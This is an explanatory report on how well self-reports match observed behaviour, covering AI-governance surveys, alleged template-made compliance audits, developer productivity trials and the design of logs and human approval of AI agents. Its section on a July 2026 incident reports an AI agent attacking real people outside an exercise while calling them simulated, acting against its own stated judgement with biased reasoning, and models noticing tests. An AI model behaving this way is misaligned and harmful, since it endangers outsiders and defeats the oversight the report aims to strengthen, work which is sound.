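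These figures measure disclosure, not the share of promises kept. A zero means that the researchers did not find adequate public evidence. The company may have done nothing, or it may have done the work without disclosing it. Wang and colleagues stress that, apart from the commitment on public reporting, the companies never promised to publish such information. They also accept that a company may have security reasons for not describing how it guards its weights. The lowest score in the study is therefore in the area where companies have the clearest legitimate reason to disclose little. Some of the companies that scored zero also do little model development, so the commitment is a poor fit for them.

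A score of 1, by contrast, can overstate what a company does. The researchers used only what companies had deliberately published and excluded leaks, press reports and outside analysis, partly for fairness, since every company then controls its own score. As a result, a company can earn a point for a document that describes a safeguard, whether or not its staff routinely use it. The study mostly compares a company's earlier statement with its later ones.

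The six highest scorers in the ranking were the six members of the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body. They may well take more care than the others, but they may also publish more. Membership itself probably earned them some points, since several indicators concern sharing information through a forum or similar body.

The scores also cannot show whether the promises changed what companies did. A company that was already testing its models before 2023 would receive the same credit as one that started because it signed. Wang and colleagues recommend that companies report what they did to fulfil a commitment, perhaps six months after making it, partly so that outsiders can distinguish between these cases.

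The commitments' wording on scope leaves a gap similar to the one in New York. The July 2023 version applied to models more powerful than the industry frontier at the time, which included GPT-4. On a literal reading, a company that had released nothing stronger than that frontier could say the commitments had not yet required anything of it. The version for companies that joined that September referred instead to models more powerful than the company's own most advanced model.

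In frontier safety frameworks, developers of the most capable models describe how they will test for severe risks and what they will do if a test goes badly. A reader can grade a framework on its text, for example on whether it specifies a test result that would stop a launch. But checking whether the developer followed the framework requires the date and result of each test and the date of the launch decision, and the developer usually holds those records. The more exactly a framework states the trigger and the response, the less room there is to dispute whether the developer followed it.

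### What executives admit in surveys

Outsiders who cannot observe a company's AI controls directly can ask its executives about them. In September 2026 the accounting and consulting firm EY announced a survey of senior AI executives and concluded that companies' controls were not keeping pace with their use of autonomous systems (EY, 2026). *EY AI Risk & Governance Survey* (Neely, 2026) reports that, of 202 decision-makers at US public companies worth more than a billion dollars, 98% said their company had a formal AI governance policy, while 26% said their company could not detect unauthorised AI agents in its own systems.

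If both percentages refer to everyone in the survey, at least 24% of the companies have a policy but no way to detect one of the more obvious breaches of it. About half of the companies trying out or using AI agents had not updated their governance to cover them. Of the decision-makers, 47% knew that their organisation had bypassed its governance processes to deploy AI faster, a figure that also appears in *AI leaders fear rapid tech deployment is encouraging staff to bypass governance* (Gonzalez, 2026).

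All of this evidence is still self-reported rather than observed. The admissions deserve more weight than the claims, because an executive gains little by telling a surveyor that the company skipped its own rules. Even so, "bypassed" could mean anything from a single late form to a system that went live with no review, and the percentage is the share of companies where it happened at least once, not how often it happened.

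The detection figure is probably too optimistic. If 26% say they cannot detect unauthorised agents, as many as 74% may believe they can. A company whose detection does not work will find no unauthorised agents, and its executives may take this as a sign that there are none. Checking whether detection works would require placing a harmless unauthorised agent on the network and recording whether anyone noticed.

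EY also has a commercial interest in the subject because it sells assurance, which means checking and vouching for other organisations' controls. One result is especially convenient for that business. Of the companies that put AI deployments through a formal assurance review, 92% found problems, and according to Neely the reviews changed decisions about deployment. That may be right, but the survey doesn't compare these companies with others that looked for problems in different ways, and the people who say the reviews were useful are the ones who commissioned them.

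Two other EY surveys from 2026 had similar findings. EY's *autonomous AI adoption surges at tech companies as oversight falls behind* (2026), a poll of technology leaders published in March, reports that 85% put speed to market ahead of exhaustive vetting, and that 52% of department-level AI projects run without formal approval or oversight. Executives probably can't know the second figure precisely, because unapproved projects are the most likely to be missing from a company's list. The 52% is better read as an impression that the problem is common.

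EY's December survey, run with the research firm Oxford Economics, covered 1,754 leaders in business and government. EconoTimes' *EY Survey Links Connected AI Controls With Reported Savings* (2026) reports that 41% said AI agents could make or approve material business decisions, but only 6% said they could monitor most or all of their agents, detect problems and recover from them. The headline finding in EY's *Organizations with connected AI agent controls more likely to report greater savings* (2026) is an association between controls and savings, both reported by the same respondents. Leaders inclined to describe their organisation favourably may report both good controls and large savings, so the association is weak evidence that controls save money.

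### Delve and the near-identical reports

The surveys report what organisations say about themselves. An auditor's report is supposed to be stronger evidence, because someone independent has checked. In March 2026 an anonymous writer alleged that hundreds of companies had not been independently checked.

In *Delve*, DeepDelver (2026) accuses the start-up Delve of selling "fake compliance as a service". Delve's software helps companies obtain SOC 2 reports and other certificates. DeepDelver, who says they work for a former client and compared notes with others, alleges that Delve wrote the auditors' tests and conclusions itself, before any independent review, and that audit firms then signed them. They base this partly on audit reports that Delve had left in a publicly accessible spreadsheet. According to Analytics Drift, the central allegation is that 493 of 494 SOC 2 reports were nearly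 identical, down to the same grammatical errors.

DeepDelver also describes being a client of the platform, which offered minutes of board meetings that had never taken place, three ready-made security incidents and ten standard risks, all of which the client only had to accept. A public "trust page" listed the client's security measures before the client had done any work. The page mentioned a penetration test, in which hired specialists try to break in, and data recovery exercises, but according to DeepDelver the client had done neither.

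The price might have been a warning. The writer says that, after negotiation, Delve offered SOC 2, ISO 27001 and a 200-hour penetration test for $6,000. Even if the whole fee had gone to the penetration test, it would have paid for testers at $30 an hour at most.

The writer's admissions about their own employer are perhaps more persuasive than the accusations against Delve. Their employer adopted Delve's standard policies, which its staff knew were inaccurate, because it had no time to rewrite them. It could then show these policies to customers, auditors and investors. On this account, at least one organisation knowingly made false claims about its security, mainly to save effort.

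Delve disputes the allegations. It attributes the similarities to standard industry templates, according to Inc.'s *The Delve scandal*, and Analytics Drift reports that Delve describes itself as an automation platform and says independent auditors issue the final reports. Templates could explain much of the similarity, since many companies use the same cloud services and describe the same controls. They would be a much weaker explanation if the reports also had the same test results, because auditors who had really examined hundreds of different companies would be expected to find different faults. The audit firms' working papers would help to settle this, because they should show what the auditors asked for, when they asked, and what they received.

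Hills reports that Y Combinator, the start-up accelerator that had backed Delve, soon asked the company to leave, and that the accelerator's chief executive cited a breakdown of trust. Observatorio Global UDLAP's *Embattled startup Delve has ‘parted ways’ with Y Combinator* reports that Delve's chief operating officer confirmed the separation, and that the investor Insight Partners deleted posts about its stake and later restored the main one. Some clients announced that they were moving to rival platforms. None of this shows that the allegations are true, since investors and customers may leave a company to protect their own reputations.

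A buyer who received one of these reports from a vendor would have been unlikely to notice anything wrong, because a report made from a template looks like any other when read alone. The resemblance became visible only when someone could compare hundreds of reports, and the people who rely on SOC 2 reports normally see one vendor's at a time.

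## Do people and AI systems describe their own behaviour accurately?

Companies have commercial reasons to describe their own controls favourably, but people with little to gain can also misjudge their own work, as a 2025 trial with software developers showed.

### A trial with 16 programmers

*Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity* (Becker, Rush and colleagues, 2025) tested whether AI tools made skilled programmers faster. The researchers work at METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models. They recruited 16 developers who had contributed to large public software projects for an average of five years. Each developer listed real tasks from their project, such as bugs to fix, and forecast how long each would take with and without AI. For nearly every task, a simulated coin flip then decided whether the developer could use AI. The developers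 completed 246 tasks, which took two hours on average.

Because the developers described the tasks before the coin flip, AI could not change what counted as a task. Some earlier studies had counted lines of code or code submissions, which can rise simply because AI writes wordier code or people split one job into several. Becker and colleagues measured time instead. In simplified form:

change in time = (average time with AI allowed ÷ average time without AI) − 1

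The developers forecast that AI would cut their time by 24%. After the study, they estimated that it had cut their time by 20%, but tasks took 19% longer when they could use AI. Outside experts were further off, with economists predicting a 39% saving and machine learning specialists 38%.

The size of the slowdown is uncertain, with a confidence interval of 2% to 39% longer. Even the lower end is far from a 20% saving. The result applies only to the tools of early 2025 and to people who knew their code unusually well. Becker and colleagues warn against concluding that AI is useless in other settings or that later models would not help in this one.

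The developers in this trial reported their own completion times for each task. The researchers also labelled 143 hours of screen recordings, 29% of the total, to see how developers spent their time. Errors in the reported times could explain the slowdown only if they differed between tasks with AI and tasks without it. The developers therefore gave times that the researchers considered usable, but drew the wrong overall conclusion about their speed. One likely reason is that no developer did the same task both with and without AI, so to say how much faster AI made them, they had to estimate how long their tasks would have taken the other way.

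### Why the follow-up was harder

METR began a second experiment in August 2025 with newer tools, more than 800 tasks and 57 developers, ten of whom had taken part in the first trial. METR (2026) estimates that when they could use AI, these ten took 18% less time (confidence interval from 38% less to 9% more) and the newcomers took 4% less (from 15% less to 9% more). Both intervals include no effect. METR considers the data unreliable and thinks the true time savings are probably larger.

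The problem was who took part and which tasks they submitted. More developers than before declined to join because they did not want to do half their work without AI. METR had also cut the pay from $150 to $50 an hour, which probably made it easier to refuse. Of those who joined, 30% to 50% said they had held back some tasks they did not want to do without AI. One developer described avoiding tasks that would take two hours with AI and 20 without it.

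Suppose a developer has ten tasks that would each take equally long by hand, and AI saves 5% of the time on seven of them and 80% on the other three. If the developer submits only the seven to a trial, the trial finds a saving of 5%, although the average over all ten is 27.5%. *Assessing heterogeneity in METR's late 2025 developer productivity experiment*, an outside analysis, used deliberately high values to gauge how much this kind of selection might hide and arrived at a speedup of about 20%, which is not meant as a best guess.

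Selection continued after tasks were randomly assigned, because some developers were less likely to finish a task if they had to do it without AI. One developer finished none of those tasks. The time records also became less reliable, because developers who set an AI agent to work often did something else while they waited, and some found it hard to say how long the original task had taken them.

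METR is considering several new designs. People might follow the rules if experiments were shorter, more intensive and better paid. Fixed tasks would stop developers from choosing what to submit, but the work would be less realistic. METR could also assign each developer to use AI for everything or for nothing. This would reduce selection among tasks, but people who rely on AI would be even less willing to join.

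### Estimates compared with logs

People are often wrong even about how much time they spend on their phones, which only requires remembering what they did, whereas estimating the effect of AI requires a comparison. *A Systematic Review and Meta-Analysis of Discrepancies* (Parry, Davidson and colleagues, 2021) combined studies that both asked people about their digital media use and logged it. Across 106 results, self-reports correlated only moderately with the logs and were rarely accurate. Questionnaires about "problematic" use correlated even more weakly with logged use.

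Self-reports can correlate with actual behaviour and still be inaccurate. If three people use their phones for two, four and six hours a day but report one, two and three, the correlation is perfect, yet every answer is half the true figure. When the correlation is only moderate, the ranking is also partly wrong. Such a survey can roughly separate heavy users from light ones, but it is a poor way to find out how many hours anyone spends on their phone.

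Craig Sewall, one of the researchers, explains in Flux that people find it hard to notice and recall what they do often and out of habit. Sewall adds that people in psychological distress seem to estimate their phone use even less accurately. Surveying more people does not remove an error that is larger in one group than in another, so a researcher who relied on self-reports could misjudge how phone use and distress are related.

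The approvers at the hypothetical bank are in a similar position, each handling more than 16,000 changes a month. An approver who opens two-thirds of the requests could honestly say they "almost always" open them. The log also has gaps, but it does not depend on memory.

### Reluctance to admit using AI

Poor memory can lead people to report too much or too little. Embarrassment usually pushes answers in one direction. This may be one reason surveys of AI use in the same setting disagree by up to 40 percentage points.

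In *Underreporting of AI Use*, Ling, Kale and Imas (2026) asked 338 university students about their own AI use and their peers'. Imas says in the Chicago Booth Review podcast *Why Students Lie About Using AI* that about 60% admitted using it, but the figure was almost 90% when the questions were about other students. Students most often said that they themselves used AI zero to one day a week, while the typical answer for others was four to five.

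If the students resemble their peers, at least one of the two figures is wrong, but the gap alone is not enough to tell which. The broadcaster KQED notes that students may be under-reporting their own use, overestimating that of others, or both. Heavy users may be easier to notice than students who work without AI, which would inflate estimates of others' use. Kale suspects that students under-report out of shame, because they do not want their peers to think they are dishonest or cannot do the work.

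A list experiment avoids the problem of guessing about others. Researchers randomly split people into two groups. One group gets a list of harmless activities, and the other gets the same list plus one sensitive activity. Everyone reports only how many they have done, so nobody has to confess to a particular one. If the first group averages 2.0 and the second 2.3, about 30% of people have probably done the sensitive activity.

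Nguyen and Goto (2024), in *Unmasking academic cheating behavior in the artificial intelligence era*, used this method with undergraduates in Vietnam. The estimated share who had cheated with AI was almost three times the share who admitted it when asked directly. This is stronger evidence of concealment than the Chicago gap because it does not depend on what students know about each other. The method still relies on students to count honestly, and it gives a rate for the group without identifying anyone.

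These results are a reason to be careful with ordinary surveys about rule-breaking. *Majority of students deny using AI when forbidden, study finds* (Times Higher Education, 2026) reports a survey of more than 6,000 students at UK universities. Of those who used AI in their degree, 67% said they would not use it for an assessment if told not to. Any other answer comes close to admitting an intention to cheat, so the share who would obey is probably lower.

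Students' embarrassment may not carry over to the workplace. Employees have a reason to hide their AI use if their manager regards it as a shortcut, and a reason to exaggerate it if their company rewards staff for adopting AI. An employer that asks staff about their AI use therefore needs to consider which answer staff think it wants.

### Asking a model, then testing it

Researchers compare an AI model's statements with its behaviour by asking what it values or would do, then placing it in a situation where that answer should matter and checking whether its choice matches. *Alignment Revisited* did this with 23 general questions and several concrete scenarios for each. One question was whether language models should avoid gender stereotypes about occupations. In the matching scenarios, a nurse or an engineer walked into a room, and the model had to choose "she" or "he" for the person who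 spoke next.

The researchers worded each general question in ten ways and counted how often the model endorsed a principle. They then counted how often its choices in the scenarios followed that principle:

deviation = | share of scenarios that follow the principle − share of general answers that endorse it |

A model that endorses a principle in nine out of ten wordings and follows it in half the scenarios has a deviation of 0.4. The average deviation was 0.37 for OpenAI's GPT-4.1 and 0.36 for Google's Gemini 2.0 Flash. Results varied widely by question. GPT-4.1's deviation was 0.06 on one moral question but 1.00, the maximum, on a question about risk, where its choices were the complete opposite of its general answers.

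*Alignment Revisited* also recommends a new session for every prompt, because a model that has just stated a principle tends to stay consistent with it for the rest of the conversation. Anyone who asks an AI agent about its rules and then tests it in the same session may see better behaviour than the agent will show later.

Some of these deviations are weak evidence of inconsistency. One general question asked whether people put looks ahead of money when they choose a partner, so the answer need not reflect the model's own preferences. Another asked whether it is acceptable to sacrifice one life to save five. A model could answer yes and still decline to sacrifice two people for five in a scenario without contradicting itself. In the nurse scenario, the model had to pick "she" or "he" even if it favoured neither, so only a pattern across many occupations would suggest a stereotype.

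The size of the gap also depends on which answers the researchers allow. *Mind the Gap* asked 24 models to compare 16 values, such as truthfulness and privacy, two at a time. It then ranked the same values by the choices the models made in 3,000 written dilemmas. A rank correlation of 1 means that both methods put the values in the same order, and 0 means that the orders are unrelated.

When the models always had to choose a side, Llama-3.1-405B's correlation was about 0.2. It rose to about 0.7 when the model could answer "equal preference" or "depends" to the general comparisons and the researchers dropped those answers. Most other models' correlations also rose. Forced answers seem to have mixed real priorities with arbitrary ones, and the real priorities predicted the models' choices fairly well. Under this method, more capable models tended to show closer agreement, but that finding comes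 from only 16 models and was not significant on a second statistical test.

Allowing neutral answers in the dilemmas as well instead lowered the correlation to around zero or below, because many models often declined to choose. Too few choices were left to produce a reliable ranking, so the low correlation does not show that the models acted against their stated values. A correlation of 0.2 between a model's stated and revealed values is therefore hard to interpret without knowing which answers the model could give.

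The researchers also gave each model its own stated ranking as an instruction before the dilemmas. This often made the model's choices match the ranking less closely, and consistently did so for Anthropic's Claude models. Giving a model a list of values is evidently not enough to make it act on them.

### The replay of the July incident

Choosing option A or B in a written dilemma is very different from taking an action. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI)'s investigation of its July 2026 incident compared a model's answers with its actions as an agent. Mythos 5 had attacked real people outside the exercise while describing them as simulated, although AISI says no real-world harm resulted. Järviniemi and colleagues asked whether better information would have prevented the attacks.

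On long tasks, an AI agent's record of its work can become longer than the model can handle, so software replaces it with a summary. The researchers took the summary from just before the attack and added as many as 16 pieces of information suggesting or stating that the target was a real person with no connection to the exercise, and that the agent was on the real internet. With each edited summary, they let the model continue its task in some runs, in a simulation with no internet access, and in other runs asked it directly about the target and what the exercise allowed.

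With about four additions of information about the victim, Mythos 5 said more often than not that an attack would be harmful and out of bounds. Yet even with all 16 additions, it continued the attack in every run the researchers observed. When they then added a section telling it not to attack, it attacked in only three of 25 runs. That is still a high rate for such a serious act, but the researchers note that developers would usually put such a rule in the main instructions, not in a summary.

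The design rules out some innocent explanations. The model had the same information when it answered and when it acted, so it had not forgotten who the target was. The researchers had asked it to judge the attack, not to predict its own conduct, and it judged correctly but acted against that judgement. If the hypothetical bank quizzed its AI agent on the rules for changing payout details, a perfect score would show that the agent could state the rules, but it would be weak evidence that the agent would follow them during a difficult task.

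Six of the seven models in this experiment frequently attacked in situations where they said, when asked, that an attack would harm real people. The exception was Claude Opus 5.5. The other models took over from a summary of Mythos 5's work, so they inherited a plan they might not have made themselves. When the researchers instead asked only whether the target was real, they found a clear gap between answers and behaviour in just three models, all of them Anthropic's.

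The models' written reasoning mentioned real-world harm in between 11% and 57% of the runs with an attack, depending on the model. Mythos 5 gave more invalid arguments than the other models when asked whether the target was real. For example, it inferred from a file of instructions for an AI coding assistant that the project's maintainer must be an AI, although many human programmers use such assistants. Every invalid argument the researchers identified supported the conclusion that the target was simulated. Ordinary mistakes would probably have supported each conclusion some of the time, so the researchers suspect "motivated reasoning" in favour of finishing the task. They acknowledge that they have only indirect evidence of how training might have caused this.

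The researchers ran eight models through 100 new simulated scenarios to see how common the behaviour was. The table shows how often each model took an attack on an outsider to its final stage, and the main explanation in its reasoning when it did not.

| Model | Runs that reached the final stage | Main reason for not going ahead |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Mythos 5 | 60% | Practical obstacles |
| GPT-6 Astra | 32% | Out of scope or harmful |
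| Claude Opus 4.8 | 8% | Practical obstacles |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 7% | Out of scope or harmful |
| Claude Opus 5 | 1% | Out of scope or harmful |
| Claude Mythos 5.1 | 0.3% | Out of scope or harmful |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 0% | Out of scope or harmful |
| GPT-5.5 | 0% | Practical obstacles |

Opus 5.5 and GPT-5.5 have the same score, but GPT-5.5 mostly held back because an attack looked too difficult. It might behave worse if an attack were easier. The low rates of the newer Claude models are also hard to interpret, because those models more often suspected that their conduct was being tested. The researchers switched off the safeguards that normally block misuse of the models for hacking, so the rates do not describe the models as customers use them. The scenarios also covered only cybersecurity exercises.

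### Causes of the gap, and when self-report helps

Poor memory probably explains much of the error in people's reports of their phone use. It matters less when people record what they did soon afterwards, as METR's developers did with each task. A diary does little to correct for the wish to look good, since a student who remembers every use of a chatbot may still deny it. A list experiment or an anonymous survey is more likely to correct for this. Language models may have a similar weakness, as *Mind the Gap* cites research in which they leaned towards socially desirable answers in surveys.

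Self-descriptions can also be inaccurate when a person or AI system lacks access to its own workings. A model asked about its conduct in a fresh conversation usually has no record of its earlier conversations, so it can only predict its behaviour. Llama-3.3-70B wrongly predicted that it would never abandon a correct answer, but nothing in that result suggests that it was hiding something. The reasoning a model writes while it works is also evidence. Järviniemi and colleagues say they could not have understood the incident without it, but they warn that it comes from the model under investigation and that they have no clear way to verify it.

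What an agent says it would do sometimes differs from what it does because a question about harm draws attention to harm, whereas an agent in the middle of a task may never consider it. A developer could require the agent to state who might be affected before it takes any step it cannot undo. That might help, but judging by Mythos 5's invalid arguments, an agent could also give whatever answer lets it continue.

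Self-report is more accurate for some questions than for others. Llama-3.1-405B's stated values predicted its choices much better when it could decline to rank values it had no clear preference between. People's estimates of their media use give some indication of who uses more, even if the hours are wrong. A record of one recent task is likely to be more reliable than an opinion about a year's work, particularly if the person has no stake in the answer.

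People can also report things that a record of behaviour leaves out. METR's data contained only the tasks that developers had submitted, so METR had to ask the developers to find out that they were holding others back.

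## What does observing behaviour directly require?

To measure how well staff at the hypothetical bank follow the approval rule, an analyst has to define the behaviour and choose what to count before turning to the logs, because the rule does not spell out what an approver has to do. The analyst then needs a record that the approvers cannot alter, a way to classify its contents, and a check on the classification. Somebody at the bank also has to be willing to act on the result.

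### Defining the behaviour and choosing the unit

A definition of a behaviour is usable if two observers working separately would put the same event in the same category. They could disagree about whether an approver "considers the request carefully", but they can use the same three timestamps to check whether the approver "opens the customer's request and the identity check before pressing approve".

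Small changes in a definition can change the result substantially. In *Soei*, Khan and Kumar K S (2026) measured how often an AI coding agent hands work back without checking it. They used the 45 agent sessions from April to October 2026 stored on the first author's work computer. They divided the sessions into episodes, each running from one human prompt to the next, and called an episode unverified if the agent edited code and then did nothing to check the edit. Their first set of classification rules labelled 42.1% of the code-editing episodes unverified, and their fourth set labelled 25.1%. The agent's behaviour was the same in both cases, but the early rules had missed some checks that did not look like tests, such as a one-line command that loads the edited file to see whether it breaks.

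The analyst also has to choose a unit of analysis. At the bank, one decision about a customer's payout details may involve a dozen actions by the agent, and an approver may handle more than 800 decisions in a working day. The approval rule applies to decisions, so the decision is the natural unit for it. The analyst would need to look at whole sessions to find out whether approvers get careless as they tire, and at individual actions to find out whether the agent looks at accounts it has no reason to open.

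Different units of analysis can give very different figures for the same work. Besides the episodes, Khan and Kumar K S looked at 322 items on the agent's to-do lists that it had marked complete after editing files. In 57.8% of them, the agent had run no check between editing the files and marking the item complete.

Sometimes the available data determine the unit of analysis. *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (Anthropic, 2026) sampled single tool calls from Anthropic's customers' agents, because the company has no reliable way to link separate requests into a session. This kind of sample over-represents agents that take many steps. If one agent needs 99 calls to repair a program and another needs one call to send a payment, the repair makes up 99% of the data.

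### Counting the occasions

*Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (2026) recommends measuring the hazard per opportunity, because an agent that repeats a step many times has more chances to go wrong. In the *Soei* data, people prompted the agent 2,336 times, but it edited code in 893 of those episodes, and 224 of these were unverified. Since this failure was possible only when the agent edited code, the rate per opportunity was 25%, compared with less than 10% across all episodes.

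For the bank's rule, the exposure is the number of changes that took effect. The analyst should take that number from the payment system, which holds the account details, not from the approval log. If the payment system shows 200,400 changes and the log shows 200,000 approvals, then 400 changes took effect without a logged approval, and those are probably the first to investigate.

### Keeping a log that nobody can quietly edit

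Each log entry needs the time, the person or agent, the account and the outcome. It should also identify the version of the AI model and the policy in force, so that someone can later reconstruct the circumstances of a decision, as Morgan (2026) argues. *Beyond accuracy* (2026) shows why the model version matters. Its repeat runs took place about five months after the originals, under a model name that the provider could have reassigned to a newer version, so the study cannot separate the effect of its settings from the effect of time.

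The log should record the outcome of each request as well as the request itself. Khan and Kumar K S found that 40 of the agent's 3,548 requests to edit a file (1.1%) never succeeded. Software that logged "file edited" when the agent made each request would have logged those 40 incorrectly.

To keep approvers and their managers from altering the record, the bank can send each event as it happens to a system that another department runs. A hash chain makes tampering easier to detect. A hash is a short code that a computer calculates from a piece of data, and it is practically impossible to find different data with the same code. In a hash chain, each entry's code also depends on the one before:

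hash of entry n = H(hash of entry n − 1, content of entry n)

If someone alters entry 500, its hash no longer matches, and neither does any hash after it. Khan and Kumar K S built a 15-megabyte log like this from their 45 sessions. Their software could verify all of it in about a third of a second, and detected a single altered entry.

A hash chain does not stop someone who controls the entire log from changing an entry and recalculating every later hash, so the bank should keep copies of recent hashes somewhere else. The chain also cannot reveal an event that nobody logged. And a log enforces nothing by itself, as Naik, Saroj and colleagues (2026) point out in *Traccia*. It can contain a perfect record of 62,000 unread requests while the approvals continue.

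### Labelling transcripts with a language model

A simple rule can classify whether an approver opened a request by comparing the timestamps. Other behaviour appears only in text. Suppose the bank wants to know whether the agent tells the approver when the name on the new account differs from the customer's. There are 200,000 transcripts, too many for people to read, so the analyst gives each one to a language model with written instructions that include the question, the permitted labels, a few borderline examples, and the option to answer "cannot tell". The model returns a label for each transcript, and ordinary software counts the labels.

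Anthropic used its model Claude to score 998,481 tool calls from 1 to 10 for risk and for autonomy, and to judge whether a person was involved in each call. Claude could also mark something as "not inferable".

To test the labels, people classify a random portion of the transcripts without seeing what the model answered. The simplest comparison is the percentage on which they agree, but this can flatter the model when one label is much more common than the other. Cohen's kappa allows for agreement by chance:

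κ = (observed agreement − agreement expected by chance) ÷ (1 − agreement expected by chance)

Suppose a person and the model each label 90 of 100 transcripts "warned" and 10 "did not warn", and they agree on 88. If they had assigned these labels at random, they would still have agreed on about 82 (0.9 × 0.9 + 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.82). Kappa is therefore (0.88 − 0.82) ÷ 0.18, or about 0.33, which is poor for a score whose maximum is 1. The bank cares most about the transcripts labelled "did not warn", and the two agree on only four of the 16 that either of them gave that label.

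People don't agree perfectly with each other either. In *(Human) Attention Is (Still) All You Need* (2026), three expert reviewers assessed the output of 280 runs of an AI research system without knowing how each run was set up. Their average kappa was 0.67. *Beyond accuracy* warns that the human labels it treated as correct are also judgements and may sometimes be wrong. The bank should therefore have two people label the same transcripts before it compares either with the model. If they often disagree, the definition probably needs revising.

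When Anthropic checked Claude's labels by hand, Claude was nearly always right when it labelled a call as having no human involvement, but it sometimes labelled calls as having human involvement when they had none. Anthropic's estimate that 73% of calls have a human in the loop is therefore an upper bound. In a study of oversight, overestimating human involvement is worse than underestimating it.

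Khan and Kumar K S checked the "unverified" and "verified" labels separately. Working blind, Khan agreed with the final rules on 25 of 30 episodes labelled unverified and 29 of 30 labelled verified. After adjusting for these errors, they estimate that 23.4% of code-editing episodes ended unverified (confidence interval 17.1% to 35.7%). The interval is wide because the audits were small. Khan was also the developer whose sessions supplied the data, and no second person rated the samples.

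A labelling method that works on familiar behaviour can fail on new behaviour. Goyal, Cen and Ho (2026), in *Audits Need Access, Data, and Compute. But How Much?*, trained small classifiers to detect lies in language models' replies. On a scale where 0.5 is no better than guessing and 1 is perfect, the classifiers with the most data and access averaged 0.99 on the type of lie they were trained on and 0.67 on other types. A bank that tests its labeller on last year's transcripts should test it again when fraudsters change their methods.

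### What "approved by a person" means

An approver who opens a request for one second meets the definition based on timestamps. The bank can tighten that definition by including how long approvers spend on a request, what share of requests they reject, or what share of bad requests they catch.

Time is the easiest to measure. *Flow-by-Flow* (2026) compares the reviewing time an organisation has (C) with the time it needs, which is the number of items (V) multiplied by the time a proper review takes (L). Oversight becomes nominal if V × L stays above C. The bank's twelve approvers have 1,680 hours a month. If a proper review takes two minutes, 200,000 changes need about 6,670 hours, or 48 approvers. *Flow-by-Flow* also cites evidence that patent examiners search less and grant more patents after promotions that cut their hours for each application, and that those patents are less likely to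 be valid.

Reviewers may skip checks even when they have time for them. *Counting the Bandages* (2026) describes an experiment in which the reviewer's prompt gave an error rate for the drafter of a brief. When the prompt gave a rate of 3% and the true rate was 30%, 29 of 40 reviews included no check of any figure. When the prompt gave the true rate, every review included at least one check. The set-up was artificial, but bank staff who believe that the agent is almost never wrong may behave similarly.

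Rejection rates are harder to interpret. According to Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026), users of the company's coding agent approve 97% of its permission requests. They could be careless, or they could be responding sensibly to requests that are nearly all harmless. The same users reject 39% of the plans the agent proposes, so they do not approve everything. *Builder, Defender, Breaker* (2026) suggests comparing the rate at which a reviewer overrules a machine with the machine's measured error rate. A reviewer who never overrules a machine known to make errors is not really reviewing its work. But a high overrule rate does not prove that the reviewing is good, and *Just AI Governance and the Forbidden-Boundary Principle* (2026) advises reading individual cases alongside the numbers.

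The share of errors caught is the closest of these measures to the purpose of the rule. Anthropic reports a study in which 1,053 paid testers used its coding agent. Partway through each session, the organisers replaced the text of one permission request with a clearly dangerous command. Only 143 testers (13.6%) refused it. The refusal rate was about 17% early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more earlier requests. The testers were not working on their own projects, so they had less to lose than a real developer would. Anthropic also published the result to support replacing these requests with an automated check. *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* (2026) reports another experiment, in which participants approved between 40% and 67% of the overreaching actions that an agent asked them about, depending on how the permission system worked.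 They did much better than Anthropic's testers, which suggests that catch rates from one setting are a poor guide to another.

Counting the errors that reviewers catch is not enough, because the number missed is unknown. *Flow-by-Flow* sets this out with p as the share of items that contain an error and d as the share of errors that reviewers detect:

errors caught = V × p × d

errors missed = V × p × (1 − d)

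If 200 of the bank's 200,000 requests are fraudulent, the bank records 180 attempted frauds when approvers detect 90% of them and 27 when they detect 13.6%. A board that saw only the number caught might think fraud had fallen.

To estimate d, the bank needs a known number of errors, so it has to either plant some or trace errors that come to light later. *Measuring AI R&D Automation* (2026) proposes the second method for AI companies. For each AI output it sampled, a company would record whether and how a person reviewed it, what defects emerged, and how long they took to find. The paper rates the feasibility of this as only low to moderate, partly because people and AI often write the same output together. The bank's task is simpler because when a customer reports a missing pension payment, the analyst can look up who approved the change and how long they spent on it.

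### Deciding in advance what a result will change

Before anyone starts counting, the bank should write down how it will respond to different results. Otherwise managers can explain away any result. The bank might decide that if approvers leave more than 5% of requests unopened, or stop fewer than 80% of planted frauds, the agent will no longer be allowed to handle every change. Instead of hiring 36 more approvers, the bank could send only the riskiest quarter of changes to people. At two minutes each, those 50,000 reviews would take about 1,670 hours, which the twelve approvers have.

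*Risk Intelligence* suggests that outsiders check whether an organisation's monitoring has any effect by asking when a risk signal last led to a material change in an AI system's deployment or configuration. If an organisation has monitored its systems for two years and cannot name such a change, either its systems have been very good or it has ignored its own data.

### Comparing the sources of evidence

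Operating logs are only one source of evidence about behaviour. The table compares the main ones, as the bank's analyst might use them.

| Source | What the analyst can learn | What stays hidden |
|---|---|---|
| Operating logs | Which requests approvers opened, and for how long | Whether they paid attention; changes made outside the logged software |
| Privacy-preserving summaries | Common patterns in the agent's conversations | Rare patterns; the details of any one case |
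| Unannounced staged tests | The share of planted frauds that approvers stop | Performance on frauds the testers did not think of |
| Interviews and site visits | Why approvers skip requests; workarounds | How often it happens; what staff prefer not to mention |
| Incident records | How a known loss came about | Losses nobody noticed; the number of occasions without a loss |

Privacy-preserving summaries are the newest of these. AI companies hold an enormous record of how people use their products, but the conversations are private. *Clio* (Tamkin, McCain and colleagues, 2024) describes a system Anthropic uses to analyse them. Claude summarises each conversation, groups similar summaries and analyses the groups, and the system aims to remove identifying details long before any person sees the results (Willison, *Clio*, blog post, 2024). Microsoft researchers took a similar approach in *Adopt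 ≠ Adapt* (2026), a study of conversations with Bing Copilot. They analysed files that held only classifiers' outputs and other measurements, and published only figures that covered more than 200 users.

The 2026 Anthropic study of agents used tools of this kind. By Claude's labels, 80% of tool calls came from agents with at least one safeguard, such as restricted permissions, and 0.8% of actions were irreversible. A person was involved in 87% of calls on the simplest tasks but 67% on the most complex. Software engineering accounted for nearly half of all calls.

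Anthropic could study oversight in more detail in Claude Code, its coding agent, because it can follow whole sessions there. New users let the agent act without asking permission in about 20% of sessions, and users with 750 sessions did so in more than 40%. But experienced users also interrupted the agent more often, in about 9% of its turns compared with 5% for new users. Measuring only approvals would have missed this increase and suggested that people supervise less as they gain experience. The company thinks experienced users have moved from approving each step to watching and stepping in, although it acknowledges that they may interrupt more because they attempt harder tasks, which need more human input.

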